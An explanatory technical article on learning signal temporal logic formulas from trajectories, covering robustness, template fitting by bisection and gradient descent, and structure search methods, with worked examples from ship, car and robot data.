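# Learning Signal Temporal Logic Formulas from Trajectories: Fixed Templates, Structure Search and Differentiable Inference

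## How a signal temporal logic formula classifies a trajectory

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about measured quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car, the position of a ship or the voltage in a circuit. An STL formula is either true or false of any recording, so a formula alone can sort recordings into two classes. Engineers can write these formulas by hand, but since the early 2010s researchers in control engineering and machine learning have also written programs that find them from examples. Such a program typically starts from recordings already marked as good or bad behaviour and looks for a formula that is true of the good ones and false of the bad ones.

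A collection of ship tracks that several papers have used gives an idea of the result. In half of its 2,000 tracks the ship behaves normally: it comes in from the open sea, passes between a peninsula and an island, and heads for port. In the other half it veers towards the island, or starts on the normal route and then turns back to sea. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, trained a neural network on these tracks and read this formula off its parameters:

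F[55,60](x < 25.89) and G[0,16](y > 23.77)

F means "at some point", G means "at every point", and the square brackets give the range of time steps. So the ship's x-coordinate must be below 25.89 at some step between 55 and 60, and its y-coordinate must stay above 23.77 at every step from 0 to 16. The formula separated the normal tracks from the abnormal ones with no errors.

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check simulated signals against requirements automatically. They added thresholds on real-valued quantities to an existing logic for the timing of events. Chip designers were early users, and Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* applies STL to a flash memory and a DDR2 memory interface from industrial partners. The newer work on learning formulas collected in Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification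 Mining* deals with road traffic, robots and heartbeat recordings, among other things.

### The parts of a formula

A trajectory, or signal, is a sequence of measured states, one for each time step. A ship's state might be its x and y coordinates. The simplest statement about a state is a predicate, which compares a measurement with a threshold, as in x > 1. A predicate can also compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. For example, x + y > 40 is true for ships on one side of a slanted line on the map. Larger formulas combine predicates using a few operators.

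| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| speed < 34 | The car is travelling below 34 now. |
| (speed < 34) and (gap > 10) | The car is below 34 and more than 10 metres behind the next car. |
| (x < 20) or (y > 30) | The ship is west of one line or north of another, or both. |
| not (gap > 10) | The car is within 10 metres of the next car. |
| G[0,60](speed < 34) | The car stays below 34 at every step from now until 60 steps from now. |
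| F[0,60](x < 20) | The ship gets west of the line at least once in the next 60 steps. |
| (speed < 34) U[5,20] (x > 100) | The car passes the 100 mark between 5 and 20 steps from now, and keeps below 34 until it does. |

"If … then" needs no separate operator, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B". Kong, Jones and Belta (2017), in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, give the example that if a train brakes within 500 metres of the platform at 50 km/h, then it stops between 30 and 50 seconds later.

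An operator's time bounds count from the step where the operator is evaluated, not from the start of the recording. The difference matters only when one operator sits inside another, because a simple formula is evaluated at step 0. In Maler and Ničković's standard example, a circuit must settle after a trigger. The signal has to come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then stay there for 300 more, which is written F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1). The outer F picks a moment, and the inner G starts counting from that moment.

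Reversing the order of the operators changes the meaning. Li and colleagues generated waves with periods of 20 and 40 steps, and on one split of the data their network learned G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08). This formula requires that, for every step from 0 to 31, y drops below −0.08 at some point between 8 and 20 steps later. The inner window is 13 steps long. A fast wave stays above zero for only about 10 steps at a time, so every window includes a dip below −0.08. A slow wave stays above zero for about 20 steps, which is long enough to fill a whole window and make the formula false.

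"Until", written U, is the most general of the time operators. F[a,b] of a statement is the same as "true until that statement", and G is "not F not". Maler and Ničković therefore need only predicates, "not", "or", "until" and a mirror image of "until" that looks into the past, and define the rest from these. Programs that learn formulas usually leave out "until", as Li and colleagues do. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, call learning with it quite challenging and a task for special search methods such as genetic algorithms. Li and colleagues also leave out "not", but their formulas can express just as much without it. When there is no "until", any "not" can be moved inwards to the predicates, where it only flips an inequality. For example, "not always above 1" means "at some point 1 or below".

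### Robustness

A true or false verdict does not show how easily a small disturbance could change it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plotted two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other satisfies it so narrowly that a little random noise is enough to make it break the rule. Fainekos and Pappas proposed measuring this difference by how large a disturbance a signal can undergo before the verdict changes.

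*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines a version of this measure for STL that can be computed recursively from a formula's parts. In the field, "robustness" now usually means this version. Here ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of a formula φ at step t, and w·s(t) is a weighted sum of the measurements at that step.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
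|---|---|
| w·s > c | w·s(t) − c |
| w·s < c | c − w·s(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and the values of ρ(φ, ·) from t up to just before t′; then take the largest result |

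G and F follow the same rules as "and" and "or", because G joins conditions across time with "and" and F joins them with "or". Conditions joined by "and" are only as strongly satisfied as the least satisfied one, so the rule for "and" and G takes the minimum.

Take the signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1 at steps 0 to 4, which Li and colleagues use as an example.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
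| x | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| robustness of x > 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −2 |
| robustness of x > 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The robustness of F[1,4](x > 1) is the largest entry in the middle row from step 1 to step 4, which is 0.1. The signal satisfies the formula, but only because of step 1. The robustness of G[0,2](x > 0.5) is the smallest of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.4. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives 0.1, and with "or" gives 0.4. If the first formula were G[1,4](x > 1), its robustness would be −2.

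To find the robustness of an "until" formula such as (x > 0.5) U[1,3] (x < 1), we check each step from 1 to 3 at which x < 1 could come true. For step 2, the relevant values are 0.1 for x < 1 at that step and 1.5 and 0.6 for x > 0.5 before it, so the smallest is 0.1. For step 3, the values are 1 for x < 1 and 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for x > 0.5, so the smallest is 0.4. Step 1 gives −0.1. The formula's robustness is the largest of these three results, 0.4.

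A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. The convention for zero varies. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfaction, while Li and colleagues count it as violation. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) also assigns the positive class only when robustness is above zero.

Bartocci and colleagues state that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness k, every signal that stays closer than k to it at all times also satisfies the formula. In the example, F[1,4](x > 1) still holds under any disturbance smaller than 0.1. Lowering x by exactly 0.1 at step 1 makes the robustness zero, which is a violation. The guarantee for nearby signals depends on how the predicates are written. The predicate 10x > 10 is equivalent to x > 1, but its robustness is ten times as large. Donzé and Maler therefore measure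 disturbances in the weighted sums inside the predicates, not in the raw measurements.

Robustness also does not reflect timing. Donzé and Maler show three signals with equal robustness for an F formula: one stays positive for most of the window, another has a single short spike, and the last becomes positive just before the window closes. A slight delay would make the last signal violate the formula. Similarly, a ship that reaches the harbour at the last permitted step can score as high as one that arrived long before. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness to account for such differences.

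### The learning problem

Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, set out the task with trajectories that carry a label for whether the system did what it should, for instance whether a car stopped successfully. In the usual notation there are N trajectories, each with a label of 1 (desired) or −1 (undesired), and the learner has to return a formula. The predicted class of a trajectory is the sign of the formula's robustness at step 0. The learner tries to make the misclassification rate (MCR) small:

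MCR = (desired trajectories that violate the formula + undesired trajectories that satisfy it) / N

On the 2,000 ship tracks, an MCR of 0.01 means that the formula misclassifies 20 ships. A formula that is true of every track has an MCR of 0.5, because it accepts all 1,000 abnormal ships. With only normal tracks in the data, the same formula would have an MCR of 0, so abnormal examples are needed to rule it out. The setup has changed little since then. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) still uses the sign of robustness as the prediction and aims for a low MCR, with TLINet as the learner.

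The formula to be learned has two unknown parts, its structure and its numbers. The structure is which operators and predicates the formula contains and how they nest. In the ship formula above, the structure is "F of x below something, and G of y above something", and the numbers are the two thresholds, 25.89 and 23.77, and the four time bounds, 55, 60, 0 and 16.

The numbers in a formula are easier to learn than its structure because they can be adjusted gradually. Raising a threshold by 0.1 changes the robustness of its predicate by exactly 0.1. Changing a time bound can have a less even effect. In the worked example, widening F[1,4](x > 1) to F[0,4](x > 1) raises the robustness from 0.1 to 1. The direction is still predictable, because a wider window never lowers the robustness of an F formula or raises that of a G formula. Replacing F with G in F[1,4](x > 1) changes the robustness from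 0.1 to −2, and there is no intermediate operator to try first.

There are also many possible structures. A single F or G over a single threshold on the ship's x or y gives 8 structures, since there are two operators, two coordinates and two directions of inequality. Bartocci and colleagues describe decision-tree learners that also accept F directly around G and G directly around F, which makes 16. Joining any two of these with "and" or "or" gives 272 more, including pairs that use the same structure twice, possibly with different numbers. Since more can always be joined, the full set is infinite. Each structure has its own numbers to fit, up to ten for a pair, and one can't tell whether a structure is any good before fitting them. A low MCR doesn't settle the choice either, because a formula can always be made larger without fitting the training data worse. Kong and colleagues therefore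 had their procedure look for a formula that was small as well as accurate.

*A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification Using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016) credits Kong and colleagues with being the first to learn both a formula's structure and its numbers from data. Before that, a person chose the structure as a template and the program fitted only the numbers, and many methods still work this way. A second family of methods searches over structures, by growing a decision tree or working through candidate formulas, and fits numbers to each candidate. The newest approach, differentiable inference, builds a neural network that computes a smoothed form of robustness and learns structure and numbers together by gradient descent. TLINet is an example of this approach.

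### What a formula offers that a recurrent network does not

A recurrent neural network can classify trajectories accurately without a formula. It reads a trajectory step by step and stores what it has read in a list of internal numbers. Li and colleagues trained a common type, the long short-term memory network, on the ship tracks. It reached an MCR of zero in 19 seconds, while the fastest of their three formula-learning networks took 27. But it outputs only a class for each ship, with no explanation of how the classes differ.

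Most people who want a formula plan to use it for a further task. Bartocci and colleagues observe that engineers often have no written specification for a system, or an incomplete one. A learned formula can fill the gap, serve as a pass-or-fail check in testing, or suggest new tests. Kong, Jones and Belta want to run the formula as a monitor to catch abnormal behaviour early, and to give it to methods that construct a controller from a specification. Both uses require a statement with a fixed meaning that other software can read, which the internal numbers of a recurrent network do not provide.

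The other attraction of an STL formula is that people can read it. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) contrasts this with methods that explain a model after it has been trained. Such an explanation may be wrong about the model, which can't happen with an STL formula because the formula is the model. Anyone with a ship's coordinates can check its classification by hand. It is less certain how much a reader can learn from the formula alone. Li and colleagues read the two halves of their ship formula as "the vessel eventually reaches the port" and "the vessel always does not reach the island". But the formula contains only one threshold on x and one on y, so a reader needs the map to connect them to the port and the island.

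## Fixing the template and fitting its numbers

Engineers often know what form a requirement should take and lack only the numbers. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, give the example of a simulated car with a four-speed automatic transmission. Its designer wants the car to stay below 120 mph and the engine below 4,500 rpm, but simulation shows that neither limit holds. To find limits that do hold, Jin and colleagues wrote the requirement with two unknowns, G((speed < π1) and (rpm < π2)), and their program set them to 155 mph and 4,858 rpm.

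A formula with gaps like this is a template. The engineer's knowledge of the system supplies the structure, which is harder to learn than the numbers. The fitted formula is also in a form the engineer already understands, so if a software update moves the fitted top speed from 155 to 160 mph, the meaning of the change is clear. Fan and Kong likewise say that templates reduce the search space and make the results easier to interpret.

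Templates suit control engineering particularly well because its written requirements tend to be vague. Jin and colleagues quote "signal should eventually settle" as a typical requirement. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* argues that simulations of a design contain much of the knowledge missing from its documents. Jin and colleagues used the following templates, where "end" is the end of the recording.

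| Question | Template |
|---|---|
| What are the highest vehicle and engine speeds? | G((speed < π1) and (rpm < π2)) |
| How high does the pressure overshoot after a sudden change at time c? | G[c,end](pressure < π) |
| How soon does the error settle, and how small does it stay? | G[τ,end](\|error\| < π) |
| How quickly can the car reach 100 mph, and at what engine speed? | not (F[0,τ](speed > 100) and G(rpm < π)) |

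G without a window covers the whole recording.

### Parametric STL and bisection

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced the formal version of templates, parametric STL, in which a parameter can replace any threshold or time bound. The paper defines a template's validity domain for a trajectory as the set of parameter values for which the trajectory satisfies the formula. If a car's speed peaks at 31, the validity domain of G(speed < c) is every c above 31.

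The validity domain is easy to search when the parameters are monotone. A parameter is monotone if raising it can only make the formula easier to satisfy, or can only make it harder. For example, raising p makes x < p easier to satisfy and x > p harder. Lengthening the time window makes an F formula easier to satisfy and a G formula harder. The parameter p is not monotone in (f(x) > p) and (g(x) < p), an example from Bartocci and colleagues, because raising it makes the first condition harder to satisfy and the second easier.

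Jin and colleagues proved that no program can decide for every template whether a parameter is monotone. In practice, they used Z3, a program that checks logical statements automatically. It settled the question for each of four sample templates in about a tenth of a second, and showed that all their templates for the transmission were monotone.

Suppose we have three normal runs of a car, with top speeds of 27, 29 and 31, and two faulty runs, with top speeds of 36 and 40. We want to fit c in G(speed < c). The robustness of this formula on a run is c minus the run's top speed, so the run satisfies the formula for every c above that speed.

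Bisection finds the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. The search begins with c between 0, where every normal run violates the formula, and 60, where they all satisfy it. The midpoint, 30, is too low for the run that peaks at 31, so the boundary lies between 30 and 60. All three normal runs satisfy the formula at the next midpoints, 45, 37.5, 33.75 and 31.875, but the run that peaks at 31 violates it at 30.94. Ten halvings narrow the interval to a width of 0.06, and each requires checking only the three normal runs. The same procedure on the faulty runs finds the highest c that still rejects both, which is 36.

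| c | Robustness of normal runs | Robustness of faulty runs | MCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3, 1, −1 | −6, −10 | 0.2 |
| 31.1 | 4.1, 2.1, 0.1 | −4.9, −8.9 | 0 |
| 33.5 | 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 | −2.5, −6.5 | 0 |
| 36 | 9, 7, 5 | 0, −4 | 0 |
| 38 | 11, 9, 7 | 2, −2 | 0.2 |

Every c above 31 and up to 36 separates the two classes. Zero robustness counts as a violation, so 36 works and 31 does not. The tightest fit lies just above 31, and the widest margin is at 33.5, where the nearest run on either side is 2.5 away. Both have an MCR of zero, so the MCR can't be used to choose between them. The tight formula would wrongly reject a normal run that peaks at 32, while the formula with the wide margin would wrongly accept a faulty run that peaks at 33. Asarin and colleagues already saw tightness and robustness as conflicting goals, and suggested offering the user trade-offs between the two.

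The fitted numbers can also be useful when the trajectories have no labels. Bartocci and colleagues describe logical clustering, which replaces each trajectory with the parameter values at which it only just satisfies the formula, then groups similar values. Here the five runs would become 27, 29, 31, 36 and 40, and a standard clustering program would group the first three together and the last two together.

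### More than one parameter

With two parameters, the boundary is a curve. Take G[0,τ](speed < π) and a car that accelerates steadily. A longer window needs a higher threshold, so many pairs of τ and π are tight. If the car satisfies the formula with a window of 10 seconds and a threshold of 60, it also does so with any shorter window and any higher threshold. One successful check therefore settles a rectangle of parameter values, and a failed check settles the rectangle of longer windows and lower thresholds. Asarin and colleagues repeat such checks in the unsettled region until that region is as thin as the user requires.

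The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parameters. At a resolution of 100 steps per parameter, covering the boundary takes on the order of 10,000 points for three parameters and 100 million for five. Asarin and colleagues accept this exponential growth as unavoidable. Each check is fast, though, because its time grows only in proportion to the length of the recording.

They also tried to compute the validity domain exactly, by turning the template and the recording into linear inequalities and simplifying these with an algebra program. They used a stabilisation template with three parameters as the test: whenever x reaches p, it must drop below p within a time s2 and stay there for a time s1. The exact method took 84 seconds on a recording of 16 samples and exceeded the ten-minute limit on 32, while the search could handle 1,024. *Efficient Parametric Identification for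 STL* describes a later algorithm that computes the valid parameter values for each part of the formula and combines them, much as one computes robustness.

Jin and colleagues avoid the exponential computation by looking for a single point on the boundary. They start from values that satisfy the template and bisect one parameter at a time, so ten parameters need ten bisections. The user chooses the order, which can change the result greatly. For the template about reaching 100 mph, tightening the time first gave 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm, meaning the car cannot reach 100 mph within 12.2 seconds while its engine stays below 4,997 rpm. Tightening the engine speed first gave 3,278 rpm and 49.9 seconds. Both results describe the same car tightly, the first at its fastest acceleration and the second at its gentlest.

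### Mining requirements from a simulation model

A fixed set of recordings may leave out the most extreme things a system can do. Jin and colleagues had a closed-loop model, meaning a simulation of the controller together with the machine it controls, so they could produce new recordings whenever they needed them. Their method alternates between fitting and testing:

1. Simulate some runs and fit the tightest formula that all of them satisfy.
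2. Search for an input, such as a pattern of throttle and braking, that makes the model violate this formula. The search, which engineers call falsification, tries to push the robustness of the formula below zero.
3. If it finds such a run, add the run to the set and go back to step 1. If it finds none, return the formula.

Suppose the first runs peak at 27, 29 and 31, and the fitted formula is G(speed < 31.1). The search then finds a throttle pattern that takes the car to 34. This run is a counterexample to the formula, but the system can behave this way, so the run joins the examples that the formula has to satisfy. The next candidate is G(speed < 34.1). Every run that the model produces counts as a positive example, so no labels are needed. The finished formula can still serve as a classifier, because a recording that violates it shows behaviour that the search never found in the model.

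For the two top speeds of the transmission model, the whole procedure took 255 simulations and just over a minute with an existing falsification tool, S-TaLiRo. In a larger test, Jin and colleagues used an industrial model of more than 4,000 blocks, representing the air supply in a diesel engine, to mine the peak intake pressure after a sudden change in fuel injection. S-TaLiRo found counterexamples to seven successive candidates but none to the eighth. The run took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

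A failed search for a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Jin and colleagues point out that the general problem is undecidable, and one of their own results shows how far off a mined requirement can be. When they used S-TaLiRo to find the minimum time the transmission stays in second gear after shifting into it, the result was 1.79 seconds. With a search they had built into their own tool, Breach, they found a case where it stayed there for only about a tenth of a second. Nothing in the first formula would have warned a reader that it was wrong. The comparison somewhat favors Breach, because they had restricted its search to more sensible combinations of throttle and brake.

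*Querying Parametric Temporal Logic Properties on Embedded Systems* had earlier posed the same problem for a related logic, but according to Bartocci and colleagues, its solution covered only templates with one parameter. Toyota, where a co-author of the 2013 paper worked, continued with the approach. *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues, 2016) joined it with model checking, which examines all possible behaviours of a piece of software.

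### Learning from positive examples only

*TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, addresses cases where there is no simulator and there are no faulty runs, such as a self-driving car on public roads. The recordings show only what the car did, and nobody can safely make it misbehave to find out where the limits are. The program takes a set of recordings and a template and looks for numbers that make the resulting formula true of every recording.

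In the speed example this leaves the runs that peak at 27, 29 and 31, and every c above 31 fits all three. Maximising robustness would be a poor way to choose c, because the lowest robustness among the three runs is c − 31, which grows with c. A limit of 1,000 has a robustness of 969 but is useless. Jha and colleagues make the same point with G(x > −100), which always has higher robustness than G(x > 0).

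One could instead minimise the absolute value of the robustness, bringing it as close to zero as possible. But the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the answer lies, which causes trouble for gradient-based optimisers. A slightly inaccurate answer may also make the robustness negative, so that some of the recordings violate the formula.

Jha and colleagues therefore replace the robustness r of each predicate with a tightness score:

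1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

Here β is a number of at least 1 that the user sets. The score is zero at r = 0 and negative below it. Above zero it rises quickly to a peak and then dies away. With β = 10 it has these values:

| r | −0.1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 2.5 | 969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.72 | 0 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

A measurement that barely clears its threshold scores far higher than one that clears it easily, and one that misses the threshold scores below zero. A larger β moves the peak of the score closer to the threshold. "And", "or", G and F combine the scores with minimum and maximum, as they do for robustness. TeLEx then picks the parameters that maximize the lowest score over all the recordings. In the speed example, this sets c just above 31.

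Time bounds need similar treatment, or TeLEx could always pick an uninformatively short window for G and a long one for F. The score of G[a,b] is therefore multiplied by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(b−a+1))), which grows with the length of the window, and that of F[a,b] by 2/(1 + e^(γ(b−a+1))), which shrinks. Raising γ puts more weight on tight windows relative to tight thresholds. Both factors are always positive, so they never change a sign, and Jha and colleagues prove that the score is zero or more exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. (They count zero robustness as satisfaction.)

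A scaling test used the wave x = t·sin(t²) and templates with up to 24 parameters. Each template set an upper and a lower bound on every one-second stretch. The optimiser that used the gradient of the score was 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free one, which failed to finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 parameters. The gradient-based fits were also tight, with robustness between 0.02 and 0.12.

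TeLEx fitted five templates to 221 seconds of recordings from a car driving through Silicon Valley, taking 5 to 47 seconds for each. One template was "whenever the steering angle is above 0.2 or below −0.2, speed is at most a", and the fitted a was 22.01. The formula is correct for that drive, but it is a weak basis for judging others because its tight bound depends on the fastest turn recorded. A slightly faster turn on another drive would violate it even if the turn was safe.

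### When a template fails

In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) ran TeLEx with three templates on a small robot example. The data were 20 trajectories of 24 steps each, in which a robot moves along a corridor past an obstacle. The robot passes the obstacle on one side in ten trajectories and on the other side in the other ten.

The simplest template bounded only x, and TeLEx found tight limits of −0.35 and 3.16. The next also bounded y, with tight limits of −1.35 and 1.27. All 20 trajectories satisfied both formulas. But the second formula's limits describe a box that covers both routes and the obstacle between them, so a robot that drove into the obstacle would also satisfy the formula. Better limits would not fix this, because the template cannot require the robot to go round the obstacle.

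The last template had two boxes, one for the early part of the trajectory and one for the late part. TeLEx could end the early window anywhere from step 12 to step 18 and start the late one anywhere from step 15 to step 20. It returned a formula whose main parts were:

G[0,18]((x > −0.35) and (x < 1.69)) and G[15,25]((x > 2.16) and (x < 3.16))

From step 15 to step 18 both halves apply, so x must be below 1.69 and above 2.16 at the same time. No trajectory can do this, so none of the 20 satisfies the formula.

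A template that fits poorly is often still useful, because the poor fit exposes a wrong guess. For the diesel engine, Jin and colleagues tried to mine how soon the pressure error settles, using the template G[τ,end](|error| < π). After four rounds the fitted τ had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still larger than the designers allowed. The template describes a pressure that settles, but in this model the pressure sometimes kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, which Jin and colleagues traced to a wrong value in a lookup table. Someone looking only for a formula that fitted well might have missed it.

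This reply does not cover the two-box case, where the guessed template was usable. Grover and colleagues note that the same template, with the same boxes, would have worked with the early window ending at step 12 and the late one starting at step 20. The fitting failed, making both windows as long as the template allowed. The tightness score favours longer windows for a G, although Grover and colleagues do not establish that this was the cause. The guarantee that Jha and colleagues prove applies only when the final score is zero or more, and their optimiser can stop at a poor local solution. Computing the robustness of the 20 trajectories would have shown the error at once, and anyone who fits a template should do this before using the formula.

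A bad fit also gives little guidance about what to try next. Suppose the speed example had a third faulty run, in which the car never goes above 28 but also never stops when it should. Any c that accepts all the normal runs would accept this run too, and the best possible MCR would be one in six. The user could tell from this that a speed limit alone is not enough, but not that the missing piece is something like F(speed < 1). To find that, the user has to look at the data or use a program that searches over structures, such as a decision-tree learner that joins many small templates together.

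### Fitting by gradient descent

Bisection requires monotone parameters. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, presented a way to fit templates without this requirement, using the software that trains neural networks. Their program, stlcg, writes the robustness of a formula as a chain of simple operations, with subtractions for the predicates followed by minimums and maximums for the operators. The software then works backwards through the chain to compute the gradient, which measures how much the robustness changes when each threshold or measurement changes slightly.

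For G(speed < 33.5) and a run that peaks at 31, the robustness is 2.5. Its gradient is 1 with respect to the threshold, −1 with respect to the speed at the peak, and 0 with respect to the speed at every other step, because only the peak affects the minimum. Leung and colleagues therefore offer smooth replacements for minimum and maximum that spread the gradient over several steps. A setting β controls the smoothing. In one of their two versions, β = 0 gives the plain average, and the result approaches the exact minimum or maximum as β grows.

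To classify runs, one chooses a penalty and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A simple penalty is the amount by which each run's robustness falls short of a margin m on the correct side of zero. Leung and colleagues use a penalty of this shape to plan robot paths. In the speed example with m = 2.5, only the threshold c = 33.5 has no penalty. With m = 1, every c from 32 to 35 has no penalty, so the result depends on where the descent begins. With small steps, descent from 20 stops near 32, and descent from 50 stops near 35.

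Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once, so it needs neither a priority order nor a search over the whole boundary. The penalty can include other goals, and the formula can form part of a larger neural network. Stlcg also processes many trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor. However, gradient descent lacks the guarantee that bisection provides for monotone parameters. It may stop at a poor solution, as the optimiser in TeLEx may, and it does not identify which other values would fit.

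As Bartocci and colleagues note, stlcg could fit thresholds but not time bounds. It steps through the recording and stores the values inside the current window, so changing a time bound changes the size of its memory, and that change has no gradient. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) removed this obstacle by processing the whole recording at once and giving each step a weight close to 1 inside the window and close to 0 outside it. The weights fall off smoothly at both ends of the window, so the ends can move gradually. Processing all steps together also cut computing time on a graphics processor by roughly 85 to 95 per cent compared with stlcg.

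Kapoor and colleagues tested the new gradients on noisy 20-step signals that were 1 from 23 to 59 per cent of the way through and 0 elsewhere. The task was to find the longest window in which G(s > 0) holds. After 5,000 gradient descent steps, at about 0.12 milliseconds each, the window they found matched the true one to within the noise.

This test is very easy. A signal of 20 steps has only 190 windows with whole-number ends, and the same program evaluated 90,000 windows on one such signal in under 2 milliseconds, so trying them all would probably have been faster than the descent. Enumeration becomes impractical when several windows must be chosen together. Three windows on a recording of 500 steps allow about 2 × 10^15 combinations, without counting thresholds.

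## Searching over formula structures without gradients

When a template fits badly, the user has to guess another. Search methods automate this by building candidate structures, fitting the parameters of each and comparing the results. Every candidate is an ordinary STL formula, so a search program can score it with exact robustness or count its errors. The difficulty is the number of candidates, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying most of them.

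### Climbing an ordered graph

The oldest method, by Kong and colleagues, searches only cause-and-effect formulas of the form F[a,b](if cause then effect). The cause and the effect each consist of pieces joined by "and" and "or", and each piece is an F or a G over one threshold on one variable. Such a formula cannot require x and y to cross their thresholds at the same moment, because each F covers only one predicate. It also cannot put an F inside a G, which rules out the wave formula G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08). Kong and colleagues suggest approximating a nested formula like this with a row of F formulas at closely spaced times.

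Some gradient-free methods order formula structures by how permissive they are. One structure lies below another if, for any choice of parameter values, every trajectory that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, "A and B" lies below A, A lies below "A or B", and G over a time window lies below F over the same window. With the parameter values held fixed, moving up the order never lowers the robustness of any trajectory. If the desired trajectories violate a formula for every choice of parameter values, the search should move up the order.

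The search goes as follows:

1. Cut each trajectory in two, by default halfway, and use the later part to look for the effect.
2. Start with every single piece. A cow's position, speed and heading are four variables, and F or G with either direction of inequality makes 16 pieces.
3. Fit the numbers of each by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse values now and then. The cost to minimise is a penalty based on robustness, plus an amount for each predicate in the formula.
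4. Stop if a formula's MCR is low enough. Otherwise drop a fixed number of the costliest formulas and combine the rest into formulas with one more predicate. Try these in order of their parents' average cost.
5. Once there is an effect, fix it and search in the same way for a cause.

Dropping formulas keeps the search manageable because the number of structures to visit then grows with the square of the number of variables, instead of doubling with each additional variable.

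Kong and colleagues tried this on 600 simulated cows, some of which wander onto a neighbour's land through a hole in a fence at (25, 60). For the effect, two of the 16 pieces made no errors, and the program chose the one with the lower objective value, G[0,3.02](y < 47.56). No single piece was perfect as a cause, but the pair G[0,0.65](x ≥ 25.00) and G[0,8.00](y < 58.99) was. The two thresholds are close to the coordinates of the hole. The run took about 16 minutes. A similar run on 600 simulated recordings of a gene network took 20 minutes and linked a high level of one protein to a later fall in another.

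However, the combined formula, F[0,12](if cause then effect), can be true of a cow wherever it ends up, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and F requires this at only one moment. For example, the cows start at x between 0 and 50, and one that starts at x = 10 fails the cause at once, so it satisfies the formula. Anyone who wants to use the result as an early warning should test the cause on its own.

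The 2017 paper by Kong, Jones and Belta dropped the cause-and-effect form but kept the graph. Bombara (2020), in *Learning temporal logic formulae from data*, objects that each extra predicate adds parameters to fit, so fitting gets harder as the formula gets longer, and that a higher position in the graph does not mean a lower MCR. For instance, adding "or F(speed < 1)" to a speed limit raises the robustness of both good and bad runs.

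### Enumerating formulas by length

Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, try every formula, starting with the shortest, without using an order to guide the search. A formula's length is its number of predicates and operators, so formulas of length 1 are single predicates. The program builds longer formulas by putting "not", F or G in front of a formula one shorter, or by joining two shorter formulas with "and", "or", "until" or "if … then". This covers nearly all of STL, including the nested formulas that the cause-and-effect form leaves out.

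The ship formula F(x below something) and G(y above something) has length 5. With two coordinates and two directions of inequality, the rules produce this many structures:

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 4 | 12 | 100 | 684 | 5,828 | 48,972 |

Many templates in the search mean the same thing. For example, "not (x > c)" is the same as "x ≤ c", and "A and B" is the same as "B and A". No program can decide in general whether two templates are equivalent, so Mohammadinejad and colleagues use a quick test that they call a signature. They randomly pick a few trajectories (typically three) and a few parameter settings (typically five), then compute the template's robustness for each combination. If these values match those of an earlier template, the program skips the new one.

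For each new formula, the program uses a form of bisection to find parameter values, but only if the template's parameters are monotone. With several parameters, it moves along the diagonal of the box of possible values, from the strictest corner to the loosest, until all the positive trajectories just satisfy the formula. Then it counts the negative trajectories that also satisfy it. If these make up less than 10 per cent of all the trajectories, the search ends. If not, the program tries the parts of the box that the first point did not rule out, and eventually moves on to the next structure.

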